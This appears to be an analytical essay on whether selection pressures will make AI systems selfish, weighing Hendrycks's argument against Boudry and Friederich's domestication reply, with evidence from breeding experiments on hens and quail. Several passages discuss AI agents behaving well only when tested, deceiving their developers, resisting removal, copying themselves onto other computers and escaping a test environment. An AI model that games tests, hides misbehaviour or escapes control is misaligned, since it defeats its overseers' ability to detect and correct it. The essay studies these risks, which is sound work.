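Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from reproducing, and many breeds have become meek and obedient as a result. Other breeders have bred dogs to fight.

Selection is directed when someone chooses which variants reproduce, and blind otherwise. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks uses the broad meaning of natural selection, which includes breeding, to show that it will apply to AI, but then predicts that AI will be selfish from what blind selection does in the wild. Hendrycks had set the distinction aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but say it greatly affects which traits selection favours.

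In the reply from domestication, a population counts as domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated because people decide which ones to build, release and discard. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

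Boudry and Friederich gave two other reasons why AI development is less Darwinian than evolution in nature. Developers borrow ideas across lineages, and they make large, planned changes instead of accumulating small ones. These reasons are weaker. Borrowing need not prevent selection, since bacteria exchange genes across lineages and still undergo it. A large redesign may break the inheritance of a bad trait, but developers tend to keep whatever made the old system successful, and the bad trait may be part of that. Boudry and Friederich themselves rely most on the fact that intelligent agents direct the process.

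They did not claim that domesticated AI is safe. An army could breed AI systems for lethality, and these would still be domesticated because people controlled their reproduction. They also agreed with Hendrycks that AI systems could become a grave danger if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI", systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. In his May 2026 Quillette essay, *Why AI Is Not About to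 Go Feral*, Boudry welcomed this distinction as much the same as his own.

The disagreement is over how close AI has come to the ecosystem scenario. Müller and his co-authors thought that techniques such as the Darwin Gödel Machine were edging closer to it. That system picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to rewrite the agent's code, and tests the new version. Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that an agent's success there depends largely on two sets of programming tasks that people chose. He contrasted this with Tierra, an older experiment in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved in Tierra although nobody had selected for them.

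| Case | Where variants come from | What decides which variants reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Wild lions | Mutation and sex | Survival and mating, without a breeder |
| Domestic dogs | Mutation and sex | Mostly breeders' preferences |
| Commercial AI models | Mostly engineers' planned changes | Developers' decisions, under pressure from customers, rivals and regulators |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A language model's changes to code | Mostly scores on tests that people chose |
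| Tierra | Random changes to programs | Success at copying inside a sealed environment |
| Feral AI (hypothetical) | Copying errors or the AI's own changes | Success at copying in the open, or the AI's own plans |

Boudry is right that the Darwin Gödel Machine is more like selective breeding than like Tierra. But the people who choose a test do not control everything that helps an agent pass it, as the boat-racing agent showed.

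### Market outcomes that nobody chose

Markets make this problem harder, because they can produce results that no firm or customer wanted. Boudry and Friederich answered with the history of two other dangerous technologies, aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Passengers care about safety, regulators enforce standards, and an airline with a bad record can fail. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures and contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power, where some critics also expected competition to erode safety, now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, even counting its accidents.

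These cases show that competition need not make a technology more dangerous, provided that customers, regulators and courts punish unsafe products. Aviation is a favourable example because an unsafe plane endangers the airline's own customers. An AI agent that deceives outsiders or quietly breaks the law may harm people other than its buyer, who then has less reason to reject it. Nuclear power is a closer comparison, since an accident can harm people who never chose the supplier, but it has been regulated unusually strictly.

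Boudry and Friederich admitted that AI may be harder to regulate than reactors or aircraft, for two reasons. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor fails, such as loss of coolant, whereas AI has so many uses that nobody can list all its dangers in advance. Engineers also understand reactors and aircraft much better than they understand trained models. They argued that neither difference is a reason to expect selfishness in particular, and that an AI system with many uses will have to pass many kinds of test.

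Müller and his co-authors objected that selection continues after a firm releases a model. Boudry quotes them as saying that platforms may then favour agents that hold users' attention, and adversaries may favour agents that are good at attacking. He answered that these platforms and adversaries are still human selectors. He compared them to the thousands of medieval breeders who produced different kinds of dog, and argued that varied preferences make it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type.

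This is a good answer for traits that users disagree about. It is less convincing for a trait that helps an agent spread regardless of what its users want, such as being hard to remove or seeming more useful than it is. Selection can be directed for one trait and blind for another. Darwin described one version of this as unconscious selection, in which people change a breed without meaning to by keeping the animals they like best. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato breeders who accidentally produced poisonous varieties.

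Whether such a trait spreads depends on how often people catch it. Suppose that in each generation, agents with the trait would gain a fraction *a* more copies than other agents, but people detect and withdraw a fraction *q* of them. The trait becomes more common if

(1 + *a*)(1 − *q*) > 1

If *a* is 10%, people can stop the trait from spreading by catching a little over 9% of these agents in each generation. If they catch only 5%, agents with the trait still multiply 1.045 times as fast as the others, and their share rises from 1% to 50% in about 104 generations. That would take 35 years at three generations a year, but less than four months at one generation a day. Hendrycks's prediction therefore depends heavily on his expectation that AI generations will become very short.

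### Opaque systems and rare failures

Bad traits are harder to catch when nobody understands how a system works. Boudry and Friederich replied that breeders produced useful plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. They conceded that such breeding sometimes went wrong, but denied that a lack of understanding makes selection blind in the way that favours selfishness.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, objected that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, agreed that this was probably true and carried some risk, but repeated that the same applied to nearly all domestication until recently.

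The comparison with breeding understates the problem of scale. If an agent fails disastrously once in 10,000 tasks, a developer who runs 1,000 tests has only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure. If customers then give the agent a million tasks, it will fail about 100 times. A breeder can also miss a rare fault in a dog, but cannot quickly make a million copies of that dog.

Müller and his co-authors also pointed out that breeders mostly chose traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which had little effect on how controllable the animals were. In an announcement by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller said that evolving AI systems would be particularly hard to control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people have so far controlled other species by being cleverer than they are. Boudry replied that chess programs have far surpassed every human player without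 becoming harder to control. This shows that ability alone does not make a system hard to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it is a poor guide to an agent that can write software and spend money.

### Agents that know how people select them

Unlike a dog, an AI agent might know which traits people are selecting for, and could then behave well only while they were testing it. Hendrycks compared this to the software that Volkswagen installed in its cars to reduce their emissions during official tests.

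Boudry and Friederich agreed that one would expect a selfish agent with this knowledge to undermine its own domestication. But they suspected the argument was circular, because an agent that hides selfish goals must already have them. They added that a Darwinian explanation would need deception to build up over many generations without designers stopping it at any stage, and that nobody had given a compelling reason to expect this.

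Selection needs only some initial variation, so the charge of circularity is not decisive. If a few agents happened to behave better when they detected a test, people would keep them and withdraw agents that misbehaved openly, so the habit could spread without any agent trying to survive. In the formula above, this habit lowers *q*. The demand for a gradual build-up is a better objection, since developers can change their tests and retrain their models in every generation.

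Boudry later argued that current language models do not deceive in the biological sense. A moth's false eyespots help its genes spread, but a deployed model's future, he said, does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. Yet in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* he had said that AI companies respond to apparent deception by retraining the model and selecting against such behavior in later releases. If so, a model's future depends partly on whether people notice its deception. He also cited evidence that newer models score better on tests of whether they behave as intended. Both sides would expect this result, because agents could improve their scores either by behaving better or by getting better at recognizing tests.

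### How close AI is to going feral

Müller and colleagues cited two studies as signs that the danger is near. In one, AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to. In the other, language models copied themselves onto other computers by exploiting weaknesses in them. Müller and colleagues acknowledged that evolution had not produced these abilities, but argued that they make uncontrolled evolution possible.

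A reader commenting on *What Does AI Want?* pointed to a more recent case, in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The case shows that people can lose control of what agents do. But agents must also escape human control over their reproduction to be feral in Boudry and Friederich's sense. They would evolve only if their copies differed and passed on those differences.

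Boudry thinks that some AI will probably go feral eventually, through an accident or a malicious release, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He also accepts a warning from Müller and his co-authors that imperfect attempts to eliminate such agents would favour the ones best at escaping, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. But he notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, and he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which well-behaved AI would help hunt down feral AI.

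That last comparison is only partly reassuring, because a parasite needs its host and Hendrycks was worried about AI that no longer needs people. Boudry acknowledged in a footnote that humans drove several large animals to extinction, which he attributed to human intelligence and technology. He thought feral AI would differ because it would face competition from domesticated AI.

Boudry and Friederich also argued that even AI outside human control might not evolve blindly, because intelligent agents could plan their own development. This would make Hendrycks's forecast of selfishness less certain. But it would offer people little protection, because the agents would be selecting traits to serve their own purposes.

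### What would favour each side

Boudry says that AI has been under "total domestication" for its entire existence, but neither he nor Müller and colleagues offer a measurement of how far people still control which systems get built and copied. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but argue that regulators cannot act on it without measurable thresholds. They want assessments to cover the whole system around a model as well as the model itself.

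One possible measure is the share of new versions and copies that go into use without a person's approval. Researchers would also need to know how often people refuse approval. If an AI system proposes 1,000 new versions and a reviewer approves every one, the AI system selects which versions are used, even though people formally control reproduction.

Hendrycks's argument would gain support if agents that evade checks or resist removal had more successors than equally capable agents that do not, over several generations and despite developers' efforts to prevent it. Boudry and Friederich's reply would gain support if such agents had fewer successors even under intense competition. Misbehaviour should then also decline on tests that developers had never used to train or choose models, which would make it less likely that the agents had merely learned to pass familiar tests. To test either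 claim, researchers would first have to decide what counts as a successor, since a firm can keep a model while replacing the agents that run on it.

To establish feral evolution, researchers would need to find unsupervised copies that survived attempts to delete them, and show that these copies survived because of differences inherited from earlier copies. A single program that copied itself would not be enough.

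## Which unit the selfishness argument assumes

The claim that selection will make AI selfish could refer to a single agent, all the copies of one model, or a team of agents that work together on shared tasks. If a firm replaces its agents but keeps the model they ran on, whether anything has lost out to selection depends on which of these units we count.

Which behaviour succeeds depends on the unit being selected. Suppose an agent takes more than its share of its team's computing time. If firms keep the agents with the best individual results, this behaviour may spread. If they compare whole teams, it may not, because the agent's team-mates lose what it gains. If a developer judges a model by the average results of all its copies, a copy that takes time from another copy does not raise the average.

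### Agents, models and species in Hendrycks's argument

One of Hendrycks's lecture slides shortens his definition of selfishness to "selfish (egoistic+nepotistic)". The two words suit different units, because an egoistic agent favours itself while a nepotistic agent favours its relatives, sometimes at its own expense. Under this definition, an agent that shut itself down to save other copies of its model would still count as selfish.

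In the abstract of his paper, Hendrycks used a larger unit, the species. He wrote that selfish species typically have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards others, and his concern was what AI would do to humans. Later in the paper, he rejected the idea that evolution works for the good of a species. He argued that a population of altruists is unstable because a few selfish members can exploit the rest and spread. He therefore expected that unrestrained evolution could leave AIs in perpetual conflict with one another.

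Hendrycks considered whether two processes that can make animals altruistic, kin selection and group selection, might also make AIs kind to people. Kin selection favours helping relatives, because they are likely to carry the same genes. Group selection favours traits that help one group do better than others, an effect he described as "in-group benevolence, but inter-group viciousness". He thought both would work against humans. AIs would be much closer kin to one another than to us and would tend to treat one another as their group, so they would cooperate among themselves and compete with us.

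He thus predicted both conflict and cooperation among AIs. The two are compatible if selection acts at several levels, as in his example of chimpanzees, which cooperate within a troop and attack other troops. But the set of all AIs, like the biosphere, has no rivals of its own kind, so selection between groups cannot act on it. Group selection would more plausibly produce many teams of AIs that cooperate internally and compete with other teams and with people.

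The argument from kinship has a similar gap. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, give the standard condition, known as Hamilton's rule. Selection favours a helpful act if

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to others and *r* is the relatedness between them. Hendrycks stated the condition backwards, writing that the ratio of cost to benefit must be greater than relatedness, when it must be smaller. This slip doesn't affect his conclusion about people, because *r* between an AI and a person is roughly zero.

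The larger difficulty is that *r* measures how much more likely the recipient is than an average competitor to carry the helper's heritable traits, not how similar the two are overall. Agents from two rival developers may be far more like each other than like any person, but if they compete to be copied, neither spreads its own traits by helping the other. Kin selection can therefore favour help between copies of one model without favouring help between all AIs.

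### Two teams of four agents

An invented example shows how much the unit matters. Team A has three cooperators and one defector, and team B has one cooperator and three defectors. Every agent starts with 10 points. Each cooperator gives up 1 point, and its team gets 3 points, split equally among all four members.

In team A the cooperators add 9 points, so each member receives 2.25. The cooperators finish with 11.25 and the defector with 12.25. In team B each member receives 0.75, so the cooperator finishes with 9.75 and the defectors with 10.75. Team A scores 46 in total and team B scores 42. Half of the eight agents are cooperators at the start, and their share in the next generation depends on the rule for copying:

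| Copying rule | Expected share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| Copy each agent in proportion to its own score | 49.4% |
| Copy each team in proportion to its total score | 51.1% |
| Replace team B with a copy of team A | 75% |
| Replace the four lowest-scoring agents with copies of the four highest | 75% |
| Copy only the best agent in each team | 0% |

Under the first rule, the cooperators' share falls because they score less than the defectors on their own team. By Price's equation, differences between the teams add about 1.1 percentage points to that share, and differences inside the teams remove about 1.7. When team A replaces team B, no selection happens inside the teams, so only the differences between them change the share.

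Replacement is also a much harsher rule than proportional copying, and this difference accounts for most of the gap between 49.4% and 75%. If the firm copies whole teams in proportion to their scores, cooperators rise only to 51.1%. Replacing the four lowest-scoring agents with copies of the four highest also gives 75% at first, because the four highest scorers are all of team A. But if the new agents form two teams with three cooperators each, applying that rule again reduces cooperators to 50%. Replacing one of these teams with a copy of the other would keep cooperators at 75%.

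Copies of one model are a special case. Suppose four identical cooperators form one team and four identical defectors form the other. The cooperators now score 12 each and the defectors 10. Copying agents in proportion to their own scores raises the cooperators' share from 50% to 54.5%, whereas the same rule reduced it in the mixed teams. In Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), an interview with the biologist David Sloan Wilson, the geneticist William Muir said of animals that if all the members of a group are clones, individual selection is the same as group selection.

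Agents that run on the same model are not always clones in this sense, because they may have different instructions or memories. A firm can select among agents with identical weights by copying the instructions of the most successful ones.

### Hens bred by the cage

In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) tested group selection in laying hens, which often peck and sometimes kill their cage-mates. The experiment began in 1982. Muir put the daughters of each father together in one cage and selected or rejected each family as a group. Each group had nine birds, according to a later review, *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*.

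Yearly deaths fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone (9.1%). Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of that gain came from survival, which rose from 169 to 348 days of the year. The laying rate rose less, from 52 to 68 eggs per 100 hen-days. Most of the improvement in survival had happened by the third generation.

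These figures show that the hens changed, but not what would have happened if Muir had selected them individually. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, describe a comparison with a commercial line whose breeders had continued for about 20 years to select hens by each bird's own output in a single-bird cage. A third line, the control, came from the same commercial stock before those 20 years and had bred at random since. All the hens had untrimmed beaks.

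| Line | Basis of selection | Deaths in 12-bird cages by 58 weeks of age | Eggs per hen in single-bird cages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Each hen's own output | 89% | Most |
| Control | None | 54% | Fewest |
| Group-selected | Results of the whole family in its cage | 20% | Second |

In the 12-bird cages, the group-selected hens laid the most eggs. The commercial hens were better only as long as they lived alone.

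Wilson's simpler version, in his introduction to the Prosocial World interview, is that Muir bred from the most productive hen in each cage, which was the biggest bully, and soon had a strain of extremely aggressive birds. In the published comparison, however, the commercial hens lived alone while breeders assessed them, so they could not have raised their output by bullying. Their aggression was probably a side effect of selection for output. A developer that tests agents one at a time and then puts them to work in teams could make the same mistake.

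The commercial line may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the unit of selection. The quail experiment by Muir and colleagues controlled for such differences better. They selected two sets of birds for body weight by the same method, with 16 birds to a cage, but caged the birds in one set with half-siblings and those in the other with unrelated birds. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed ones. Mortality was 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the mixed ones. The researchers chose individual birds in both sets, but in a family cage a bird that harmed its neighbours was harming relatives, and this counted against it.

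The hens complicate both sides of the argument about AI. Humans controlled reproduction in every line, so all the birds were domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's standard. They wrote that in domesticated evolution everything depends on the breeders' desires. The commercial breeders wanted eggs, but they also got birds that killed one another when kept together. Human control was therefore not enough to prevent harmful behaviour, and how aggressive the hens became partly depended on the unit the breeders assessed.

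But the group-selected hens also count against a general claim that selection produces selfishness. Muir's selection was strong enough to transform the line within a few generations, and it made the hens more peaceful.

### How cooperative teams treat outsiders

Group-selected hens were safe for their cage-mates, but this does not show how they would treat strangers. Craig and Muir (1996), in a companion paper also called *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, observed the three lines in their home cages and then staged contests between pairs of birds from the control and group-selected lines. In their home cages, the group-selected hens fought least and the commercial hens most. In the contests, group-selected hens were no gentler than control hens, and group-selected males were more aggressive than control males and tended to dominate them. The males had lived alone and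 laid no eggs, so this is only weak evidence that selecting for peace within a group makes animals hostile to outsiders.

Pigs gave a different result. Muir told Prosocial World that one breeding company selected pigs by group and quickly improved their welfare, but new owners dropped the line because its pigs lost fights when mixed with other pigs. Those pigs seem to have been peaceful towards everyone. Selection between groups evidently determines how members treat outsiders only if that treatment affects the group's success.

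The two teams of agents show why. Suppose each cooperator obtains the 3 points it adds by overcharging customers by 3. The agents' scores stay the same, so replacing team B with a copy of team A still raises cooperators to 75%, but customers' losses rise from 12 to 18. If a regulator fines a team 4 points for each overcharge, team A scores 34 and team B scores 38, so the firm would keep team B instead. Selection between teams can therefore favour agents that cooperate within their team and disregard everyone outside it, including humans, as long as harming outsiders does not lower the team's score.

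Hendrycks could reply that humans lose whichever unit selection acts on, because no successful unit would include them. He argued that groups of AIs and humans would not outcompete groups of AIs alone unless the humans added value. The reply works only once people have nothing useful to contribute, and until then the most successful groups may include both humans and AIs.

Even if Hendrycks is right about the eventual danger, the unit of selection affects which safeguards would work. Agents that compete individually might gain by exposing one another's misconduct. If they succeed or fail as a team, an agent that reports a team-mate may harm its own prospects, and the team could conceal how it treats outsiders. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this. Hendrycks makes a related point in one of his slides, where people who want slightly more than a third of their neighbours to belong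 to their own group can end up living in highly segregated areas, although nobody wanted that much segregation.

### What copying decisions would have to show

The advertising and law-breaking agents in Hendrycks's paper are hypothetical, so they do not show which unit firms really select. To find out, researchers would need records of decisions to keep, copy or discard AI systems, with answers to these questions:

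- What did the firm assess? It might be one agent's work, a team's output, or the average performance of a model across all its users.
- What did it then copy or discard? A firm could identify team A as the better team but build the next team from copies of its highest-scoring member. All four members would then be defectors, although the firm had compared teams.
- Where did the trait come from? If an agent takes computing time from others because of its instructions, a firm can remove the habit by replacing that agent. If the habit comes from the model's weights, every other copy may have it too.
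- Did harm to outsiders affect the decision? Complaints, fines and lost customers matter only if they reach whoever decides what to copy.

A firm might also make decisions at several levels, adjusting individual agents every week, comparing teams once a quarter and changing models once a year. Frequent selection inside teams can outweigh occasional selection between them, unless something restrains it as egg-eating restrains worker honeybees. In large teams with the same payoffs as in the example, copying agents by their own scores every week would reduce cooperators from 75% to about 2% in a year, so a firm that compared teams only annually would have few cooperators left to favour.

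## Whether teams of AI agents are individuals by these tests

A firm can copy or replace its agents, its teams and its model separately, so it can change them on different schedules. A person's body, mind and motives stay together. Kulveit (2025) pointed out in *The Pando Problem* that nobody who reads about Reinhold Messner reaching the summit of Everest asks whether his body, his mind or his motives got there. In an AI system, however, one set of weights can run many conversations under different instructions, and a firm can move an agent's instructions and stored memory to another model.

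Kulveit argued that human ideas of individuality lead to two opposite mistakes about AI. People may expect an AI system to have more stable goals than it does, although its behaviour depends heavily on context. They may also overlook cooperation between systems that seem separate only by human standards. For example, some safety schemes set one AI to check another as if they were rival players in a game. Kulveit compared this to fencing with a toothpick in each hand, where a real fight is hard because whatever controls one hand has too much information about the other. Copies of one model might be poor rivals for a similar reason, since each could predict the other's moves. The analogy is not experimental evidence, but it supports his advice to check whether a safety argument still works when the AI is divided into individuals differently.

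Coordination doesn't make a group a unit of selection. A person's two hands coordinate well, but a biologist has no reason to count the pair as one. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) makes a related distinction, arguing that a combination of human and AI could have some properties of an evolutionary individual and still need further organization to be a cognitive one. To find units of selection, we have to ask what gets copied, what the copies inherit, and whether inherited differences affect how many further copies are made.

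### A swarm, a shop and an archive

The answers to these questions depend on the kind of team. The simplest kind is a swarm of instances (running copies) of one model that someone starts for a single job and then shuts down. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic described a research tool that works much like this. A lead agent breaks a user's question into parts and starts several helpers, which search at the same time and report back.

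The helpers receive different parts of the question, and what they write also varies by chance. The next swarm inherits none of these differences because it starts from the same weights and general instructions. Starting another swarm is therefore more like manufacture than reproduction. The lead agent decides how many helpers to start, but the company chooses the model and instructions for all later swarms.

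A lasting team keeps its own records and division of roles. In a trial called Project Vend, Anthropic had AI agents run a small shop in its office. By the end of 2025, one agent ran the shop, another acted as its manager, and a third handled custom merchandise. During the trial, Anthropic moved the shopkeeper to newer models. The team could therefore keep its roles and business records while its agents' weights changed.

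This is inheritance over time within one team, without offspring. Godfrey-Smith noted that reproduction in the evolutionary sense involves more than replacement or turnover, and replacing the shopkeeper's model does not produce a second shop. The variation is between versions of the same team at different dates, and its operators decide what to keep.

A team template is a written description of a team's roles, instructions and tools, which people or software can copy and edit when the team does well. The Darwin Gödel Machine, published in 2025, copies and edits single agents in this way. The same procedure would work for teams if each entry in its archive described a whole team. A new template would inherit most of its parent's text, the edits would supply variation, and copying followed by editing would count as reproduction. Which templates left descendants would depend largely on test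 scores, although people would choose the tests.

A template looks nothing like the working team it produces, but parents and offspring need not look alike as long as the form reliably returns. Godfrey-Smith showed this with cases like that of ferns, many of which alternate between two forms. The familiar fern makes spores, each of which can grow into a small, often heart-shaped plant, and the sex cells of these plants join to produce a new fern. Templates and working teams alternate in a similar way, except that the working team doesn't make the next template. Its score only determines whether the old template is copied.

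Some updates are harder to classify. Suppose a firm takes one useful instruction from a successful team and adds it to a hundred others. Godfrey-Smith discussed a biological parallel, the prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins of the same kind take on its shape. He thought it very doubtful that this was reproduction, because the prion passes on a single feature to something that already exists. The same doubt applies to the firm's update, which adds one instruction to existing teams. Overwriting all of another team's settings is closer to reproduction, since little of the old team remains.

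### Rating the three cases

The ratings below use Godfrey-Smith's B (narrowness of the bottleneck), G (reproductive specialization) and I (integration), then Clarke's policing and demarcation. They assume that the swarm leaves no notes for later swarms and that nobody has copied the shop team. The ratings are judgments based on how the systems work, because no one has measured selection in any of the three.

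| Measure | Identical swarm | Lasting shop team | Copied team template |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | High in form only: all helpers start from one model, but no earlier swarm supplied it | Cannot be rated: the team has founded no other team | High: one written description starts each new team |
| G | None: no helper founds a later swarm | None: no part of the team founds another | High: the template founds new teams, and the working agents do not |
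| I | Low to intermediate: helpers depend on the lead agent but hardly on one another | Intermediate to high: the roles rely on one another's work and on lasting records | Intermediate: it depends on the roles the template describes |
| Policing | High: helpers start alike, and nobody copies one for doing well | Intermediate: roles limit rivalry, but operators can replace one agent and keep the rest | High if each template is copied whole |
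| Demarcation | Very low: every new swarm has the same starting point | Low: its records set it apart, but no descendants inherit them | Intermediate to high: copies inherit the edits, and the edits can affect test scores |

Like a mule, the shop team is distinct and its parts work together, but it has no offspring. Clarke requires only the capacity to undergo selection, but that capacity has to rest on something dependable, such as a standing practice of starting new shops from the settings of successful ones. It isn't enough that operators could copy the shop's files, because the same is true of almost any computer file, including a spreadsheet.

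The template comes closest to being a unit of selection, even though its working teams may be less integrated than the shop. Its policing rating is the least certain in the table. If an editor builds each new template from the best-performing roles in several old ones, the roles are competing, and selection no longer acts only on the template.

### How far a swarm is like a muscle cell

The swarm has good policing but almost no demarcation, the same combination of ratings that led Clarke to deny that a muscle cell is an organism. Suppose a firm runs 100 identical swarms, which score 70 on average. The best ten average 80 because of luck and easier questions. The firm then starts 100 new swarms from the same weights and instructions. If the questions are about as hard as before, the expected average is still 70. Choosing the best ten makes no difference because nothing that distinguished them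 has passed to the new swarms.

The result is the same for the muscle cell, but for different reasons. Clarke's *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals* describes transitions as failures by smaller individuals to keep their evolutionary independence. The body suppresses a capacity that the muscle cell's free-living ancestors had, but no earlier swarm ever had that capacity. A body cell that escapes the body's restraints can therefore multiply and form a tumour, while a helper that someone forgot to shut down would just keep running unless it also had some way to copy itself.

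Clarke defined policing by its effect, so the swarm can count as having it even though its members have no inherited differences to restrain. Starting every instance from one set of weights removes variation, as a one-celled stage does in an animal. Shutting all the instances down together prevents any of them from leaving more successors than the others.

In this comparison, the base model and its general instructions correspond to the animal. If swarms do useful work, the developer may keep the model in service or build on it, much as healthy muscles help an animal to breed. A forecast of which AI systems will become common should therefore count models or sets of instructions, not swarms.

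Training a new model on the swarms' work would do little to change this. If a developer used the records of 1,000 swarms equally, each would contribute 0.1% of the training data, and every later swarm would start from the same model, so the differences between swarms would disappear after one round of training.

The comparison fails if a swarm leaves something that only its own successors receive. Suppose each swarm writes a file of notes, and the next swarm on the same project reads it. Swarms on different projects would then inherit different notes. If the firm also used the most helpful files to start more swarms, lines of swarms could undergo selection even though every instance still had the same weights. Whether swarms can undergo selection therefore depends on how operators use them, and a small change in a swarm's design could change the answer.

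### The objection that teams are tools

A sceptic can accept all these ratings and still deny that any of the teams is an individual, on the grounds that teams are tools and any copying is done by people. On this view, a template that someone copies has not reproduced, just as a recipe has not reproduced when a cook writes it out for a friend.

Godfrey-Smith's concept of scaffolded reproducers, which rely on something else to copy them, answers part of this objection. HIV evolves even though the cells it infects do the copying. People can also do the copying. Growers propagate Red Delicious apple trees from cuttings, so all of these trees come from a single tree in Iowa. If a mutation made some trees' fruit redder, and growers took more cuttings from those trees, the mutation would spread even though growers did the copying. The concept of ecological scaffolding extends this point to groups,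 such as the bacterial mats that form around reeds.

These replies work for the template, which can be a unit of selection for as long as the copying lasts. They don't work for the swarm, because outside machinery that makes identical things produces no variation for selection to act on. For the shop team, they show only that regular copying could make it a unit of selection.

AI teams also need more help to reproduce than the bacterial mats do. The bacteria divide by themselves, and the reeds only keep the mats apart. In an ordinary AI team, neither the agents nor the team can reproduce without outside software and someone to run it, so the team is scaffolded at both levels. Godfrey-Smith observed that reproducers like viruses depend on other things that reproduce differently, and for AI teams those other things include people.

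The sceptic has a better argument, which is that improvements can come mostly from engineers rather than from selection. Suppose template A completes 60% of its tasks and template B completes 40%, for an average of 50%. A firm makes three copies of A and one of B, which raises the average to 55%. Its engineers then improve every copy by 10 percentage points, which raises the average to 65%. By Price's equation, selection contributed 5 points and the engineers' editing contributed 10. The sceptic would still be wrong to say that no selection occurred.

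The reply from scaffolding also applies to ordinary tools. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, considered the objection that AI is no more special than a hammer, since hammer designs also change, and people pass them on and come to depend on hammers. He accepted the similarity but argued that AI can learn from a person and respond immediately, so the two could come to depend on each other much faster.

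This difference affects how quickly a partnership might develop, but not whether selection occurs. A hammer's design may have many descendants even though a hammer learns nothing. The shop team keeps useful records but has no descendants. A template can therefore be both a tool and a unit of selection. Calling it a tool describes how people use it, but a forecaster also needs to know whether differences between templates affect which ones people copy.

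### If operators stopped choosing and copying teams

Operators both choose teams and copy them. Rainey reported an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell that tested copying with and without choice in bacteria. They grew 60 small communities, each starting with equal numbers of red and green cells. Every 48 hours, they chose 30 communities and used two samples of about 100 cells from each to start the next 60. When they chose the communities closest to an even mixture, mixed communities persisted for 35 rounds. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green cells took over every community.

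If operators likewise kept copying team templates but picked them at random, templates that performed better would no longer tend to leave more descendants. The templates would change only through editing and chance. But selection inside the teams might continue. For example, if agents kept reusing and copying certain stored notes, those notes could fill a team's memory whether or not they helped the team, much as the green cells took over.

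If the operators also stopped copying, there would be no continuing selection between teams in any of these cases. The swarm would end with its job, the template would stay in its archive, and the shop would run until it lost money or access to its computers. If there were ten such shops, the weakest might close first, which would raise the average quality of the rest, but without new shops, improvements could not accumulate over generations.

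An automated archive is a less clear case. If a program copies, edits and tests templates, selection between them could continue after people stopped paying attention. That selection would still depend on the program, on tests that people wrote and on computers that people maintain. The templates would therefore pass a test that only requires copying without an operator's approval each time, but not the stricter test of doing without a scaffold.

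To pass the stricter test, teams would have to obtain computing time for themselves, copy their roles and settings together, and pass on differences that affected how many further teams they founded. The studies of self-copying AI that Müller and colleagues cited cover only part of this. An agent that copied only itself would found a population of agents rather than a new team, just as a single red cell cannot found a community of red and green cells.

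According to Rainey, in Doulcier and colleagues' models of such communities, offspring continued to resemble their parents after the scaffold was gone because the cells had evolved ways of restoring the right mixture. AI agents could have similar heredity if they re-created their team's division of roles wherever someone restarted them. But the AI team would still need a way to multiply, whereas the bacteria could already multiply and lacked only heredity at the community level.

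### Teams that include people

Unlike a team of AI agents, a team of humans and AI would have some members that can multiply without an operator. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) argued that as humans and AI become more dependent on each other, they could come to function as one evolutionary individual, with selection acting on the combination.

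Rainey's 2023 paper described a simple way this could happen. A law would require everyone to have a personal AI device, and the contents of a parent's device would be copied to the child's. Each pairing of a person with a device would differ from others, these differences could affect how many children people had, and children would inherit from both the person and the device. The AI would not have to enter human genes. Aphids and their *Buchnera* bacteria form a similar partnership.

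The arrangement meets Lewontin's conditions in principle, but the device's contents would have to last for a human generation. If yearly software updates preserved 90% of what distinguishes one family's device from others, only about 7% would be left after 25 years (0.9²⁵). If everyone's device also ran on one of a few common models, the pairs would differ mainly in their human members. Rainey noted that parents already pass on phones, applications and subscriptions to their children, which shows that some transmission occurs, but not that the transmitted differences are large or lasting enough for selection to act on them.

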